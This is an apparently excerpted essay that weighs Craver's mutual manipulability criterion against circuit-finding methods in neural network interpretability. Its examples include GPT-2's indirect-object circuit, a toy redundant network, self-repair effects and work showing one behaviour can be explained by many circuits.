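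They also replaced the output of the duplicate-detecting heads with output from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate-detecting heads therefore seem to pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. Neither result meets CR1e, which requires putting a head's clean activation into a corrupted run and seeing the model favour "Mary". That experiment is easy to run, and the copying result suggests that a name mover would pass.

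Two of the 26 heads, the "negative name movers", would probably fail the criterion. They attend to the right name and then lower its score, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Disturbing them alters the output, so they satisfy CR1i. But stimulating them would make "Mary" less likely, so they fail CR1e if the phenomenon is that the model picks the right name. If the phenomenon is instead that the model gives "Mary" a particular score, they may well belong to the mechanism, because they help set that score. Which heads qualify therefore depends partly on how the researcher describes the output.

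The best-known figure from this work is the circuit's faithfulness. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when every head outside it was replaced by an average. This test doesn't correspond to any clause of MIE, because it concerns the set of heads as a whole and involves no stimulation, since the heads still receive the task sentence. Faithfulness is also a poor guide to which heads belong in the circuit. A simpler circuit that left out several heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the full circuit missed it by 0.46, though other tests more easily showed the simpler circuit to be incomplete.

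The same difficulty affects any definition of a circuit based only on reproducing the model's behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a subset of the model that can fully recreate that behaviour on its own. The entire model satisfies this definition, and so does a valid circuit with added components that contribute nothing to the behaviour.

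Some more recent scoring methods are closer to MIE. *LAWFUL* (2026) starts from one input and takes activations from a second, altered input. To test sufficiency, the researcher patches the altered activations into the circuit alone and checks whether the output changes as it would if the whole input had changed. To test necessity, the researcher patches them into everything except the circuit and checks whether that change is absent. The first test corresponds to CR1e and the second to CR1i, and both use activations from actual inputs. Both tests still assess the components as a set, so a passing score does not establish that any particular component is relevant.

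### Changing the input or retraining the model

Craver's original top-down condition requires a change to the behaviour. For a network, Mechanistic Validity equates this with changing the inputs on one page and with training the behaviour away on another. To test theName Movers in the second way, researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 small (train it further) until it could no longer pick the right name, then check whether these heads had lost the structure in their weights that lets them copy. According to the second page, researchers rarely run this test, although constitutive relevance requires it.

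Craver's own examples, such as brain scans of people performing a task, support the first account because the experimenter triggers the behaviour through its input. CR2* makes this explicit. Constitutive relevance, at least as Craver understands it, therefore does not require retraining.

Varying the input is a lenient test, however, because anything that passes on the relevant information will respond. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of the model's internal state at one word position in the earliest layer. The website excludes this state from the circuit for any particular task because every computation depends on it, as a factory depends on its power line. Unlike a power line, which carries the same current whatever the factory makes, the state at the second "John" changes when the name changes and passes the change on, so it would meet MIE.

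The website's remedy is a specificity test, in which ablating the circuit should harm its own task and leave other tasks alone. Its case study notes that Wang and colleagues did not run one. Such a test would show whether "the indirect object circuit" is a good name for the 26 heads, but not which heads belong to the mechanism, since one part can work in several mechanisms. For example, some of the 26 are induction heads, which researchers already knew from their role in continuing repeated sequences.

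Retraining is open to the objection that nobody can intervene ideally on a whole with respect to its parts. Fine-tuning removes a behaviour by adjusting weights, ordinarily including those of the name movers, so it affects them by a route that does not pass through the behaviour. The 2021 remedy of intervening on the input does not help, because retraining leaves the input unchanged and alters how the model responds to it. One could freeze the name movers' weights and train only the rest of the network. Their copying structure could not then change, and any change in their activity would come from altered heads upstream.

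Neither outcome of the test would be decisive. If the name movers lost their copying structure, the training might have damaged them incidentally. Researchers could check this by training away an unrelated behaviour to a similar degree and comparing the damage. If the name movers kept their structure, the training might have broken another part of the circuit. Similarly, cutting a worm's motor neurons stops it from reversing but leaves intact the touch neurons that were part of how it reversed.

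*Mechanistic Validity* also argues that ablation is a weaker test in networks than in animals, because an ablated network has no time to adjust whereas a biological lesion leaves a permanent deficit. This contrast is mistaken, because animals can recover from permanent lesions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work showing that zebra finches stop singing at once when a song region is suddenly silenced, but recover their song after permanent lesions there. The equivalent experiment in a network would be to remove a head permanently and then retrain the model on the task. This differs from training the task away, and success would show that the model can do the task without the head, but not that it did the task without the head before retraining.

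Retraining is more informative about a whole circuit than about a single head. According to Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling theory, a proposed set of components is wrong if something can change the phenomenon without changing any member of the set. Fine-tuning offers many ways to look for such a change. If some round of training abolished the behaviour while all 26 heads kept both their weights and their activity on task sentences, those heads could not be the complete mechanism. One place to look is the model's MLPs, the processing layers that alternate with attention. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs untouched when they measured faithfulness, but when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

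## Where does the criterion mislead or give no verdict on a network?

The author's own toy network has an input x that is either 0 or 1. Three units, h1, h2 and h3, copy x, and a fourth unit, c, is always 1. Nothing takes h3 as input. The output is on if h1 + h2 + 2c is at least 3, so it is on when x is 1 (the sum is 4) and off when x is 0 (the sum is 2).

This network turns its output on when x is 1. Units h1 and h2 both carry the signal, and either would be enough. The constant c raises the sum close enough to the threshold for either unit to push it over, and h3 does nothing. The table shows the results of experiments on each unit and what they imply under the original criterion (MM) and the 2021 revision (MIE), which requires inhibition, excitation and activation experiments to succeed with matching activity.

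| Unit | Set to 0 when x = 1 | Raised when x = 0 | Varies with x? | MM | MIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (or h2) | Sum falls to 3, output stays on | At 1, output turns on | Yes | Relevant | No verdict |
| h3 | No effect | No effect | Yes | Indeterminate | No verdict |
| c | Sum falls to 2, output turns off | At 1.5, output turns on | No | Indeterminate | No verdict |

MIE yields no verdict on any unit, even though the whole mechanism is visible. This isn't an error, because failing MIE implies nothing about a part, but a researcher who relied on MIE alone would have no confirmed components. MM identifies h1 and h2 as components. It leaves h3 and c indeterminate because h3 responds to the input but doesn't affect the output, while c affects the output but doesn't respond to the input.

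### Redundant parts

The two h units behave like a pair of kidneys, the example Craver and colleagues use to explain why MIE is not a necessary condition. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma by itself, and usually both do. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, so the inhibition experiment shows no effect unless the body is under unusual strain.

One remedy is to silence h2 first. With h2 held at 0, silencing h1 turns the output off and stimulating it turns the output on, so h1 meets every clause of MIE. The idle unit h3 still fails, no matter which other units are silenced. Wang and colleagues did much the same when they tested some heads in the indirect object circuit only after removing others.

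The remedy also admits parts that the intact system hardly uses. Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which take over copying the name when the usual name movers are gone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classes these as cases of preemption, in which one cause stops another from having its effect. For example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock arrives, but Billy's would have shattered it if Suzy had missed. Kidneys are different, since both contribute all along. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can record what the head sends to the output in the undamaged model. Whether a backup head then counts as a component depends on the phenomenon, because the head has little to do with how the intact model picks a name but a good deal to do with how the model keeps picking the right one after damage.

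Backup heads are one form of self-repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, describes another, the "Hydra effect", in which later layers of a language model compensate for an ablated attention layer by changing their behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* adds that the amount of compensation varies from input to input. An ablation score therefore measures a component's contribution minus whatever the rest of the model compensated for, so a low score may mean either that the component contributes little or that the rest of the model compensated well for its loss.

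It is tempting to infer self-repair whenever patching makes a component look important and ablation makes it look dispensable. Khemais proves that the two can disagree in a model with no repair at all. In the simplest version of the proof, a score is the sum of two components' contributions, and the decision depends on whether it is positive or negative:

- On input A each component contributes 1, so the score is 2.
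- On input B each contributes −½, so the score is −1.
- Copying one component's value from A into the run on B gives 1 − ½ = ½, and the decision flips.
- Deleting one component from the run on B gives −½, and the decision stays the same.

Deleting one component from the run on A doesn't flip the decision either, since the score falls only to 1. Patching moves the score by the difference between a component's two values, while ablation moves it by the component's value on the current input, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. Khemais also found the pattern in a small trained transformer, where a patch at one site more than restored the other input's output, although ablating that site left most answers correct. Demonstrating self-repair therefore requires showing that later components change their activity after the ablation.

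Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, tested for redundancy by removing one attention head at a time and rescaling another head in the same layer to see how much of the damage this could undo. In the Qwen2.5 family of language models, the best substitute undid 27% of the damage on average at 1.5 billion parameters and 44% at 14 billion. Larger models have more heads to choose from, which could explain some of the increase, but the figure still rose, from 16% to 27%, when Chen and colleagues allowed only two candidates per head. The results show that heads overlap in what they can do. They don't show that the model would compensate for a missing head on its own, since the substitutes undid only part of the damage and the experimenters did the rescaling.

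Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated strictly redundant components in a large language model, meaning a group in which all are active and any one is enough to produce the effect. Components with the same effect usually add to one another, so each makes a measurable difference. In the toy network, silencing h1 lowers the sum from 4 to 3, which a researcher would notice by measuring the sum but miss by checking only whether the output is on. Graded measures such as the logit difference therefore let many redundant parts satisfy the inhibition clause. They help less when a second contribution adds almost nothing to the first, and they do not reveal an inactive backup.

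Those cases require ablating components in combination. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs. That is manageable, but larger combinations soon become too numerous to test. Mueller suggests a test that needs less computation, which keeps a component if either ablating it harms the behaviour or injecting its activity produces the behaviour. This test would correctly admit h1 and h2 and exclude h3, but it would also admit c.

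### Parts that never change

The constant c corresponds to Craver and colleagues' other example, the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which is the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Turning the spindle directly drives the bike, so the spindle can pass MIE. Without the bracket, pedalling wouldn't move the bike, but nobody can drive a bike along a flat road by altering the bracket's shape. Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as a component. They say that every mechanism relies on such stable structures, which top-down experiments don't detect because the mechanism depends on them staying the same.

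Raising c's value to 1.5 turns the output on when x is 0, but c never takes that value in ordinary operation, so the experiment violates Matching. c satisfies the activation clause as worded, because it is always active, but the control condition of x = 0 shows that the input does not affect it.

The choice of ablation matters even more. Component c always outputs 1, and setting it to zero stops the behaviour. Replacing its output with its average, or with its value on another input, has no effect because the replacement is also 1. If later components rely on a head's average output, as Wang and colleagues suspected, mean ablation preserves that average and so doesn't test whether the behaviour needs it. A circuit found this way describes what varies between sentences and takes the constant outputs for granted. That is a reasonable aim, but the circuit may not list everything the behaviour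 needs.

The mutual manipulability criterion does not determine which supporting factors to include in a mechanism. For both oxygen in the worm and the bracket on the bicycle, bottom-up interventions succeed and top-down interventions fail, yet Craver wants to exclude oxygen and include the bracket.

### Too many parts between input and output

In a transformer, almost every component lies on some path from the words of the prompt to the prediction. Craver and colleagues require a component to contribute as well as lie on a path, but small contributions are widespread. In practice, researchers choose a minimum effect size, and this threshold largely determines which components are selected. Mueller observes that it turns graded effects into a yes-or-no list.

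A high threshold can drop real steps from a circuit. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one component may strongly affect a second, and the second may affect the output, even though changing the first doesn't change the output. Mueller gives a case from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. A published circuit for this task contained a feature, or direction in the model's activations, that promoted the next number, but showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller then searched for a circuit that explained this feature's activity. The new circuit ran from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number sequences and then of increasing sequences. It also contained a feature for numbered citations, which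 may only reflect the texts in the sample. In Craver's terms, Mueller moved down a level, from the mechanism for continuing a list to the mechanism for one of its parts. This is a better way to recover missing steps than lowering the threshold for the whole circuit, which would admit many other components.

Some components satisfy every clause of the criterion but don't help explain the behaviour. The state at one word position in the earliest layer was one example. A more extreme one is the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Copying the whole stream, at every word position, from a clean run into a corrupted run restores the behaviour, and copying it in the other direction removes the behaviour. The residual stream therefore satisfies MIE for any behaviour that depends on the input. This verdict is correct, but it doesn't explain how the model picks a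 name, just as citing the whole nervous system doesn't explain how a worm reverses.

A network can reuse the same components for different tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium: indirect object identification and naming the colour of one object in a list. Taking the most important 2% of heads for each task, they found that 25 of 32 were the same. Both tasks use heads that detect a repeated word and movers that copy the answer. In indirect object identification, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, as in GPT-2 small, whereas in the colour task "content gatherer" heads point them towards the right object. MIE can rightly accept the shared heads for both tasks, but a researcher who wants to know what is distinctive about one task needs something else.

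Neuropsychologists use double dissociation for this purpose. If damage to one brain area impairs reading and spares face recognition, reading may simply be the more fragile ability. If damage to another area does the reverse, that explanation fails, and the two abilities must depend on at least partly different mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues come close to such a result for the two sets of steering heads. Preventing the content gatherers from attending to the question cut accuracy on colours from 49.6% to 35%, about chance for three colours. These heads were not among those important for names. The inhibition heads were important for names, but disturbing them slightly improved the model's score on colours. The remaining test is to ablate the content gatherers and confirm that the model still picks the right names.

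A one-way dissociation is easier to find than a double one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs used a single rule and others combined several. In one model, they ablated the components that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs. Accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. This could be because the extra components combine rules, or because longer proofs suffer more from any damage. It may be impossible to find the reverse dissociation, in which damage impairs single-rule proofs but spares combined ones, because combined proofs include the single-rule steps and should fail when those steps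 do. Double dissociation is therefore useful only when neither task contains the other.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for a circuit single out one answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

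Many interpretations are possible because a neuron's activation is graded and a gate has only two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is low when both inputs are 0, intermediate when one is 1 and high when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the boundary between 0 and 1 is set below the intermediate value, and an AND gate if it is set above. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These results don't establish how many circuits a language model has for a task, but anyone who assumes there is only one needs to justify that assumption.

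For a fixed list of candidate parts and a fixed set of experiments, MM cannot yield two rival lists of components, because each part gets one verdict. This is an advantage over testing whether a circuit can do the job alone, since several rival circuits can pass that test. In the toy network, six circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly when the other units are at zero: any set that contains c and at least one of h1 and h2, with or without h3. MM doesn't favour the circuit with h1 or the one with h2, because it tests parts singly in the intact network, where both units carry the signal. Many of the 85 circuits are presumably different selections from the parts that the full network uses.

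The advantage disappears when researchers disagree about what the candidate parts are. Researchers could treat h1 + h2 as a single component. Setting this sum to 0 when x is 1 turns the output off, setting it to 2 when x is 0 turns the output on, and it takes both values in ordinary operation. The sum therefore passes MIE, although neither unit does alone. Craver's criterion does not determine which way of dividing the network is right.

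Williams and colleagues reply that there need not be one right way to divide a network. They reject the assumption of "One True Decomposition" and recommend judging a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Biologists, for example, study the same animal as organs, cells and molecules. This answer works well for the toy network, since the sum is made of the two units and both descriptions can be true. It is less satisfying for the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed. They mention a pragmatic view that accepts several explanations as long as each allows researchers to predict and control the behaviour. But if two explanations predict different results for some intervention, at least one of them is wrong, and a pluralist should want the experiment done. The choice comes down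 to convenience only when no available intervention separates them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that evidence identifies a class of explanations that the experiments cannot tell apart, and that a successful ablation of a circuit is "not yet a unique localisation".

Claims that two models share a circuit raise a further difficulty. Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary version of their proof model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They took the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each and divided the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads in the two lists, which gave 0.67. This looks like strong agreement, but many heads had tied scores, and the software had broken the ties by taking heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. A separate scoring method, which produced no ties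 at the cutoff, gave an overlap of 0.006, about what would be expected by chance. Ablation within either model would not have exposed the mistake, because it lay in the comparison.

### Relevance without a role

Researchers may still not know what a component does after it passes every clause. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* distinguishes causal relevance, which ablation, patching and steering can establish, from causal role, which is what the component does. Craver's criterion concerns relevance. It mentions a part's activity, φ, but Matching compares the kind and size of that activity across experiments and doesn't test whether a researcher has described its function correctly. A head that passes might copy a name, or it might mark the position from which a later head copies the name.

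The paper recommends identifying a component's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs and working out which downstream quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on the duplicate-detecting heads, varying names and positions separately.

Even if we knew every component's role, we would still not know how the roles depend on one another. The paper's example is a study of mice preparing a movement during a delay. Activity on both sides of a region of the motor cortex predicts the movement. Each side might sustain its own activity, both might hold it redundantly, or each might need the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, activity did not return to normal before the delay ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the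 plan and restore it in the other. Silencing each side separately and scoring the animal's behaviour would not have revealed this organisation, just as ablating h1 and h2 one at a time does not reveal the relation between them.

Inferring a mechanism from an intervention thus always requires assumptions, and Lin and Liu (2026) checked in *Position* whether researchers state them. One assumption is that a patch does not work by activating a normally dormant route in the model. Khemais notes that patching a subspace of a model's activations can activate such a route and still pass the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity. Matching would not reliably detect this, since every patched value may also occur on real inputs.

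Lin and Liu read ten interpretability papers, including Wang and colleagues'. None had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. In eight, a score such as faithfulness wholly or partly replaced a statement of why the evidence supported the causal claim. The other two were mainly critiques of existing methods. The counts are weak evidence about the field at large, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again report no paper with a dedicated section. However, those coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell what the body of each paper left out.
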